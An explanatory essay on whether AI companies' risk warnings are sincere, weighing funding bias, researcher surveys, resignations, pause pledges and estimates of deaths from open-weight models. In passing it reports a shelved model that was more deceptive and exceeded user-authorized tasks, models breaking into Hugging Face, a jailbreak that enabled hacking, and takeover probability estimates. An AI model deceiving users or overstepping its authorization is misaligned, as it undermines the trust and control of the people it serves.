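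AI companies' trials of their own models look more like drug trials, except that it is less obvious in advance which result the company wants. Finding little danger lets it release a model quickly and with fewer safeguards, while finding serious danger supports the case for keeping weights private and makes the model sound powerful. When Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 helped people write better plans, it added safeguards that cost money and annoyed some customers, so that result also had drawbacks for the company.

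### What can a funding link establish?

The differences in results among the main trials of AI and biology are better explained by how the trials were designed than by who paid for them, which suggests that money isn't deciding the results.

| Trial | Who ran or paid for it | Group with only the internet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot experiments, 2023 | Researchers linked to SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee | No | Presented as a warning |
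| RAND, 2024 | RAND, also an Open Philanthropy grantee | Yes | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | Yes | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Clearly better written plans |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Funders included an AI industry group and a biosecurity funder | Yes | No significant difference in the laboratory |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Reflection AI, which publishes open weights | No | Presented as reassurance |

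Grantees of the same foundation produced both a warning and a null result, and the null result came from the trial with a proper control group. The two sets of experiments without one reached opposite conclusions, each of which suited the people who ran them. There are too few trials here to prove anything, and the later ones used better models, which could explain Anthropic's results without any bias. But whether a study had a proper control group was a better guide to its reliability than who funded it.

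A funding link helps readers see which mistakes to look for and is a good reason to ask for the data. But it cannot show that a finding is false, or even that the money changed it, since worried donors would fund researchers who were already worried. To show that funding affected the findings, we would need many studies of the same question with different sponsors, as medicine has.

We would also need to know about unpublished studies. Medicine had the same problem, and many countries now require researchers to register a drug trial before it starts, so that a sponsor cannot quietly drop one that goes badly. Hong and colleagues registered their study voluntarily. An AI company or foundation that paid for five trials and published only the most useful one would break no such rule, and outsiders would probably never learn of the other four.

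## Do those who warn act as if they believe it?

People can profit from a warning and still believe it, so who paid them is weaker evidence of their beliefs than what they gave up, or refused to give up, for it.

Conduct can show whether people sincerely believe their warnings and whether they act consistently with them, but neither sincerity nor consistency makes a warning true. A doctor who smokes and tells patients to quit is inconsistent, probably sincere, and correct. A man who gives away his house because he expects the world to end on Tuesday is sincere and consistent, but he is wrong.

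### Scott Alexander's defence

On 15 October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander rejected three theories about the warnings as "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026): that they advertise the product, that they distract people from present harms, and that companies use them to win rules under which only a few big firms may build AI. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

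These arguments are mostly about whether the leaders are sincere, and they work best against the claim of a deliberate conspiracy. They provide little evidence against a milder theory, that the leaders believe their warnings, have noticed that giving them helps, and so give them more often or at more useful moments.

### Are researchers outside the companies as worried?

Alexander relied on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and several colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The quoted wording also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

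The same team had asked about this in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version of the question, which asked what probability respondents put on "future AI advances causing" this outcome. It reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 researchers. The 2023 survey worded the question in several ways, and Alexander does not say which wording produced his 2024 figure, so part of the apparent rise in worry may come from a difference in wording.

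*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio, an academic who shared the 2018 Turing Award, said 20 percent. Amodei was about as worried as Bengio, and more worried than the typical researcher of 2023.

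Worried people may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI's future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 round for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare traits they knew for people who never replied, and worry was not one of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk* shows how large the effect can be when people choose to take part. The audience of a public event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question.

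Bias of this kind could inflate the survey's result but probably could not produce it alone. If 40 percent of researchers see a risk of at least 10 percent, and they are one and a half times as likely to reply as everyone else, they will make up half of the replies. If only 10 percent of researchers were that worried, they would have to be nine times as likely to reply to make up half.

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 round because of how the questions were framed. Researchers who have never thought about extinction may write down 5 or 10 percent when asked for a number, and few researchers name extinction when asked an open question about what worries them most about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies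 that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

Later evidence is consistent with the earlier survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent.

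So Alexander is right that concern extends well beyond the companies. He has not shown that outsiders are "just as" concerned, which would require comparing the answers of academics and company employees in the same survey. The results are also weak evidence of what researchers think about open models, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and think open weights reduce it.

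Alexander added that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun, like Amodei, held his view before he had a company.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

In October 2013 Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. That month he joined a long conversation about strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was already warning that superintelligent AI could destroy the world. Alexander cites this conversation as proof that Amodei's concern came before any financial interest.

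MIRI's edited transcript (2014) shows Amodei discussing "potentially world-ending AIs", but often as a sceptic. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to make people happy by making them smile and then, once powerful enough, filled the world with smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI" and suggested that many dangerous AIs might first make mistakes that kept them from working at all. According to MIRI's summary, he also expected that examining the internal state of an AI that answers questions would not be too hard, and that people would rally behind safety fairly easily.

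Amodei took the subject seriously when he had nothing to gain from it, but he became more alarmed after he joined the industry. His warnings therefore changed, whereas Alexander says the leaders gave the "exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei may have become more alarmed because the technology improved or because his interests changed, and the 2013 conversation doesn't show which.

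Alexander's evidence from 2017 is better. Amodei was then working on safety at OpenAI, which was a nonprofit with no product. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI developers could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as a policy adviser. Hedley suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?"

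That is one side's memory of an office dispute. But the proposal closely resembles the coordinated slowdown that Amodei called for in September 2026, which critics compared to a cartel. OpenAI had no sales to protect in 2017, so that was probably not why he came up with the idea. However, the passages Alexander quotes do not mention biological weapons, hacking or open weights, the subjects on which the charge of regulatory capture mostly depends.

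### The government order of June 2026

The warnings had at least one result that nobody using them as a ploy would want. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national who used that model or Mythos 5. This was the first export control to target specific AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality on a shared cloud service.

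The models were offline for nearly three weeks. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent.

Anthropic's own warnings probably did not directly cause the ban. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had reportedly told the administration the models were a security risk, because someone had found a jailbreak that let attackers use them for hacking. But Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that models of this class could hack better than almost anyone, and that it could sell one only because of its safeguards. An official who believed both statements had good reason to be alarmed when the safeguards failed, and much more reason than if nobody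 had called the model dangerous.

This supports Alexander's claim that a plot would be foolish, though companies do adopt foolish plans, and this one might still have looked clever in April. But it is poor evidence of sincerity. People show they believe something by accepting a loss they could have avoided, and Anthropic did not choose this one. It fought the order, calling it disproportionate and warning that it could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

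Anthropic also argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability the government was worried about. The Next Web pointed out that defenders of open weights make the same argument when they say that restricting one model does not remove an ability people can get elsewhere. It added that Anthropic could reply that a company can withdraw a model it sells but not one it has published, and called that position coherent and "extremely convenient".

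That month Anthropic was also proposing to give a government agency the power to stop dangerous releases. Its objection to the order was not necessarily hypocritical, because the framework it proposed would have put legal limits on that power. But it recognized the drawbacks of a hasty restriction more quickly when the restriction applied to its own model.

### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI did give up a planned release over safety concerns. On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

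A company that only wanted its models to sound dangerous could have published the alarming results and sold the model anyway. But deception and overstepping are also product defects. Businesses do not want an agent that misleads them while it has access to their email, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier. The decision may well have made sense for both safety and profit.

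The cost was also temporary, because in November OpenAI began selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards, despite its "Critical" rating for hacking. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence of how much money the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe.

### The people who left

Individual employees have sometimes taken a clearer financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this could cost him about $2 million in equity. After these terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back equity that former employees had already earned. His refusal was still sincere, because he made it when he thought he could lose the money.

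Jacob Coxon helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then left Anthropic in September 2026, shortly before its shares went on sale. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, though the amount is not public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

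Coxon's account is unusually useful for judging his former employers' sincerity, because he was accusing them of recklessness and had no reason to flatter them. If he is right, they were understating their fears in public, whereas we would expect them to exaggerate if the warnings were marketing. But he could only report on people he knew, and researchers who talk to each other about extinction every day may not be typical of the company.

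Other researchers supported him. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

People who resign are acting in line with their warnings, which is strong evidence that they are sincere. But their resignations are weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone, because people have given up far more than $2 million for beliefs that turned out to be false. The resignations also don't show that those who stay are insincere. An employee might stay for the money, because they think the danger is smaller, or because they expect to do more good from inside.

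### The promise to pause

The best evidence that Anthropic acts inconsistently comes from its own safety policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

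That may be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had several competitors. The promise was easy to keep then because no model came close to triggering it. Anthropic withdrew it as its models were approaching the abilities it had warned about, when keeping it might have become harder. That is a good reason to give little weight to a company's voluntary promises, even sincere ones.

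Seven months later Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Amodei had proposed that the leading companies slow down together, so continuing until they agreed did not contradict his proposal, but it meant his call for restraint had not yet required much from Anthropic.

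### Why Anthropic keeps building

Amodei builds AI while warning about it partly because he expects enormous benefits. *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he has worked on AI for twelve years because "it could dramatically raise the quality of human life". He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Someone who believes that and also sees a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe can sincerely want to build AI and also fear it.

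That explains why someone should build AI, but not why Anthropic should. Anthropic justifies its own role with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful company competes at the frontier and its rivals copy its safety practices. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks resembling Anthropic's, though they may have arrived at them independently under similar pressures. He also points out that Anthropic can have this influence only by continuing to advance the technology it calls dangerous. Rivals that copy Anthropic's promises can also follow it when it drops one.

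Whether this strategy reduces the danger depends on how much Anthropic's example lowers the chance of catastrophe and how much the extra competition raises it, and nobody can measure either. Suppose the chance would be 20 percent if Anthropic closed. If its example lowers that by four percentage points and the competition raises it by two, the chance is 18 percent with Anthropic in the race. If the competition raises it by six instead, the chance is 22 percent. Two people who are equally afraid of AI can therefore disagree about whether to work there.

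Alexander defended a version of the strategy in a later essay, *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", which is roughly what Coxon did. Alexander still preferred a global pause, but he wanted to keep what he called plan C available if that failed. Under plan C, the companies that take safety seriously would build up a lead, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, and use the remaining time to make it safe.

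Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He thought it natural to ask whether people who expect AI to destroy the world and build it anyway belong to "some kind of death cult". His main argument was that a good rule of conduct should still work when everyone follows it, and that plan C fails this test because every company and country can decide that it is the responsible one and must therefore build the AI first. He saw little practical difference between plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, and expressed sympathy for the Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights.

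Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". He also thought that public resignations clearly work. Coxon's resignation at least drew more attention than most company reports, and Amodei called for a slowdown within days of it.

Neither critic's argument requires Anthropic's leaders to be lying. If anything, both arguments are stronger if the leaders are sincere, because a company that privately thought the danger was invented would have no moral reason to stop.

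### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning against it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

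The statement counts against the view that safety groups work on behalf of the closed laboratories. A group that had spent years warning about extinction attacked Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from those warnings, in the same month that Anthropic sold its shares. The statement is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because the organizers were mostly collecting signatures for a judgement about facts that were already public.

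The signatories also disagreed about AI itself. They included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organize the 2023 call for a pause, thinks the danger of extinction is real. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted it. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published five days after the statement, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Both men could find Anthropic's conduct inconsistent with its warnings, although they disagree about whether the warnings are correct.

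## How much should a warning from an interested party count?

Anthropic might gain from strict rules on powerful open models and Nvidia might lose, but neither company's interest shows whether such models are dangerous. Someone who rejects a claim solely because of its origin commits the *genetic fallacy*. The LibreTexts textbook page *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a president who dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated" without answering it.

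The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* describes two mistakes. One is to reject a factory owner's pollution studies because they suit the owner, even though they may be sound. The other is to reject advice because the adviser doesn't follow it. Critics of AI companies risk the first mistake when they point to Anthropic's profits, and the second when they point out that the company keeps building what it warns about.

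Motive does matter when the evidence is testimony. If a company publishes code that breaks into a browser, other people can run it and see whether it works. But if the company says only that its experts tested a model and were worried by what they found, we have to decide how far to trust the company.

*Argument Screens Off Authority* uses the analogy of a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9 percent. If we know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, whether or not it is night. Similarly, the more of the evidence we can check, the less we need to know about the speaker. The speaker's motive therefore matters more for warnings about biology, where researchers keep much of the evidence secret, than for warnings about hacking.

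### A worked example

*Bayes' rule* is the standard way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then a company warns that it is. We need to know how likely the company would be to give this warning if the model were dangerous, and how likely if it were not.

Suppose 30 out of 100 models are dangerous and the company, because it profits from warnings, issues them for 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones. It would then issue 27 correct warnings and 42 false ones. Since 27 of the 69 warnings are correct, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 30 to about 39 percent.

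A disinterested source might also warn about 90 percent of dangerous models, but only 10 percent of harmless ones. It would give 27 correct warnings and 7 false ones, so its warning raises the chance of danger to about 79 percent.

| Source (invented figures) | Warns if dangerous | Warns if harmless | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger if it does not warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
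| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Warns equally often either way | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Loses from warning | 30% | 2% | 87% | 23% |

A warning from an interested company is weak evidence, but still evidence. The company's silence would be stronger evidence than its warning, because it has a reason to warn. The last row could describe a company that earns its money from open models. Such a company rarely warns, so its silence is weak evidence, but we should take notice when it does warn.

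A company can belong in different rows for different claims. Anthropic gains if customers believe a competitor's free model is dangerous. When Anthropic warns about a model it is about to sell, it may impress investors, but the company may also have to delay the launch.

Nobody can measure how often a company would give a false warning. If the false-warning rate in the first row were 30 percent instead of 60, a warning would raise the chance of danger to 56 percent instead of 39. We can get some idea of the rate from how selective a company has been. OpenAI rated o3 below its "High" level for biology and rated the Astra models "Critical" for hacking, so it does not call every model equally dangerous.

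People can also disagree because they started with different beliefs. Someone who saw only a 5 percent chance of danger would move to about 7 percent after the interested company's warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford analyse fallacies in this way, treating an argument's strength as a matter of degree that depends on the evidence and the listener's prior beliefs.

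### What makes a warning more credible?

A warning deserves more weight when something makes the speaker less likely to give a false one, such as a loss that comes with every warning. Suppose the company in the first row had to delay its own product by three months whenever it gave a warning. It might then warn about 80 percent of dangerous models and only 20 percent of harmless ones, and a warning would raise the chance that the model was dangerous to 63 percent. Even if the company chose to accept the delay, that would show only that it believes the warning.

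A method that outsiders can repeat also discourages false warnings, because the speaker may be caught. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that when an interested party's information can be verified, a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and what the party wants may be able to get all the relevant information without hearing from a competitor. One way is to treat missing evidence as bad news. If a car seller could show an inspection report but doesn't, the car probably failed the inspection.

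Hearing from both sides is not generally enough for a less-informed decision-maker to learn the truth, but it can be if the sides' interests are sufficiently opposed. Developers of open and closed models have strongly opposed interests, which should help the public learn the truth about hacking, where both can publish tests. This opposition helps less with secret evidence about biology.

A test should also be able to come out either way. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn doubted that the 2023 biology experiments could have come out differently. If 1a3orn is right, those experiments belong in the third row of the table and should not change anyone's mind.

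Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a review of cancer drug research in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. We therefore learn little from a company's favourable result, but an unfavourable one is striking. We should be just as struck when a safety group reports that a model adds little danger, or when an open developer reports that its own model adds a lot.

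It also helps if critics repeat the work and get the same result. The philosopher Goldman warned laypeople against choosing between experts who disagree by simply counting them. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds nothing, because they would agree with him even if he were wrong. Suppose two companies from the first row of the table give the same warning. The chance of danger rises from 39 to 49 percent if they reached their views independently, but stays at 39 percent if the second would have repeated the first one's warning whether or not it was true. It would take six independent warnings of this kind to outweigh one from the disinterested source.

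*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes the principle that opinions add no weight unless they are independent. The principle does seem too strict if we know little about the expert the others are following, since sensible people's trust is some evidence that the expert is reliable. But the principle is still a good reason not to be impressed by a long list of organizations that all cite the same few papers.

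Agreement from a critic is stronger evidence than agreement from a supporter, because the critic would have preferred a different result. The start-up AISLE doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. If it had tried to reproduce the whole search with small models and failed, that would have supported Anthropic better than praise from Anthropic's partners.

A whole field can share a bias too. Goldman notes that researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. A shared bias is harder to notice than one company's motive because the other experts a layperson might ask have it too.

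Finally, a speaker can say in advance what would make them withdraw the warning. For example, a company could promise to stop saying that its models help novices make viruses if someone repeated the 2025 laboratory trial with current models and again found no significant difference. A company that expected that result would be reluctant to make the promise.

A dated prediction has a similar advantage. Goldman thought past performance might be a layperson's best guide to an expert. In his example, only an expert can predict today that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People can check Dario Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological attacks because it came with a date, but nobody can refute a warning that AI "could one day" help with such an attack.

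### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

A worst-case argument depends on how likely the disaster is and how many people it would kill. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated both for open models. He thought that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths each year "in expectation". This is an average over possible outcomes. In most years nobody would die, and in a rare year tens of millions might.

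Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he said had killed about 30 million people, and guessed that the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1 percent of 30 million is 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He did say that a few possible outcomes would be far worse than the rest and that one attack might inspire others, both of which would raise the average.

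| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Deaths in a pandemic | Other assumption | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 points | 30 million | None | 100,000 |
| 0.1 points | 100 million | None | 100,000 |
| 0.1 points | 30 million | None | 30,000 |
| 0.01 points | 30 million | None | 3,000 |
| 0.33 points | 2.5 million | None | 8,000 |
| 0.33 points | 30 million | 35% chance that the model is capable enough | 35,000 |
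| 0.33 points | 30 million | Closed models already cause 40% as many deaths | 60,000 |

Greenblatt guessed that there was a 35 percent chance that o3, at its best, had passed the danger thresholds in companies' safety policies. His figure of 100,000 deaths is for a model that can significantly help amateurs, and the laboratory trial did not show that o3 could do this.

The last row covers the alternative to publishing the weights. Greenblatt compared open models with closed ones that have very good safeguards. The programmer antirez argues that leaks from the big laboratories are the real danger, because one employee with access could copy a closed model's weights. If leaks and jailbreaks of closed models already cause some deaths, keeping weights private saves fewer lives.

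Righetti (2025) made a more detailed estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had also published the policy paper that 1a3orn criticized. He considered AI that enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped plan an attack. He estimated that, without new precautions, such AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group from 0.15 to 1 percent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave a typical figure of 8,000 instead of 14,000.

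Righetti's figures cover AI in general, so only part of the increase would come from open weights. But 14,000 is the central estimate in a lopsided range from 1,200 to 305,000. The average is probably several times higher, so the gap between Righetti's and Greenblatt's estimates is smaller than it looks.

Both estimates depend heavily on how many people would try. Righetti assumed that, without help from AI, about three in every 100 million capable science graduates would attempt to make such a virus in a given year. If the true rate were ten times lower, the number of deaths would be too. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that terrorists already have many easier ways to kill large numbers of people and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there were few potential bioterrorists, but found it hard to be confident that none would make a slightly competent attempt.

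In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 percent if governments required closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Together, these measures would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing an expected 850 deaths a year if each epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 255,000 if each kills 30 million. The published summary does not include an estimate of how much of the reduction would come from closed weights alone.

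### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of 100,000 deaths counts only harm. 1a3orn argued in 2023 that any serious policy must also count the benefits of open models. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn reasoned that if open AI led to faster cures for several cancers, it could be worth even a hundred such attacks. That comparison favors open models too much, because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people and most of Greenblatt's expected deaths come from pandemics.

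Greenblatt weighed the benefits separately. He valued each life lost at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, which put the yearly cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He wrote that publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 percent, compared with releasing the same model in closed form, to match that cost, and he doubted that it would.

*Beyond the Binary* cites a study's projection that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent to national GDPs in the long run, but says there is little research on open-weight models. If open weights were worth a twentieth as much as open-source software, their value would at least match Greenblatt's lower figure. However, people get much of a model's value even when it is closed, so the comparison should count only the extra benefits of open weights, such as lower prices, private use, outside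 research and help for defenders like Hugging Face.

Greenblatt thought the most important benefit was to AI safety, because outside researchers can study and modify open models and the public learns what AI can do. He put the chance of AI taking control from humanity at roughly 30 percent, and thought open models at this level probably reduced that danger enough to outweigh the deaths. So he concluded that people whose main worry is an AI takeover should not campaign against such models, although he would not campaign for them either. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research.

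This part of his argument depends on a very small change in the chance of human extinction. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, a change of one in 82,000 in that chance changes the expected number of deaths by 100,000. If open models lowered the chance by that much, they would offset a year of Greenblatt's expected deaths, while raising it by the same amount would double the harm. Commenters on the post gave reasons to doubt the benefit. One had found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's large open models, and another feared that open models would help countries such as North Korea.

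Another commenter called much of AI safety research "self-serving nonsense" because AI companies and employees who own shares in them agreed that open models would be deadly. This is the genetic fallacy. It was also an odd response to Greenblatt's argument about open models, since he had just argued against campaigning to restrict them.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject using estimates like these for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government should be able to explain any probability it uses to restrict people's freedom. They give limits on open models as an example of a burdensome policy that would need such an explanation.

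They see three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. An astronomer can combine observations of small asteroids with physics to estimate the chance of a large impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which varies greatly between people. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

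We cannot solve this by trusting the forecasters with the best records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right and another who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of at least 10,000, yet with a common scoring method it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which of them was better. They also suspect that forecasts of extinction are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study the subject.

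Their objection is weaker for biological attacks, because we know something about past pandemics and about laboratory work. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares superforecasters with experts on biological risk in the same tournament. The superforecasters' median estimate for a catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen was 0.8 percent, and the experts' was 3 percent, about four times as high. For extinction caused by one, the medians were 0.01 and 1 percent, which differ by a factor of a hundred. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from pandemics is closer to the question about catastrophe, but his belief that open models reduce the danger of a takeover has all the problems that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

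Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who reject these forecasts make forecasts of their own. Her examples were calling a risk "negligible" and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, to which she responded "by how much?" Hickman has a stake in the subject because she works for the forecasting site Metaculus, but readers can check this argument without trusting her.

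Doing nothing also implies a view about the probability. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The precaution is worth paying for if the chance of the disaster is above one in 1,000. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not it names a number. It doesn't need a precise estimate, but it does need some reason to think the chance is above or below one in 1,000.

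Hickman also argued that forecasts are useful because people can update them. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent, and by 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70 percent. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good case for forecasting wars, where evidence arrives every week and the outcome is soon known, but it does not show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

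Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the danger turned out to be negligible. A reader reasonably asked whether policies should also work well if the danger turned out to be high. Checking who orders synthetic DNA seems to meet both standards. Greenblatt thought much better checks could remove most of the risk from models at the level he was discussing. They would also make it harder to misuse biology without AI.

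### Tiny chances of vast harm

Multiplying a harm by its probability can lead to strange conclusions when the harm is large enough. Suppose extinction would prevent a quadrillion future people from being born. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth a million lives. By this reasoning, almost any restriction on AI would be justified if someone could argue that it had such an effect and nobody could show that it did not.

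Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs anything we would give up on earth by believing. A well-known objection is that another god might punish people for believing. Arguments about open models have the same problem. One person can say that publishing weights slightly raises the chance of extinction by helping a reckless government, and another can say that it slightly lowers the chance by helping safety researchers. If neither can support the size of the effect with evidence, the enormous number of lives at stake gives us no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

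Greenblatt's estimate for pandemics, an added risk of one in 1,000 a year, is much larger than this. People insure against risks of that size, and researchers can gather evidence about this one by running better laboratory trials and studying past attacks. It would be a mistake to dismiss the estimate as another Pascal's wager just because the harm is very large.
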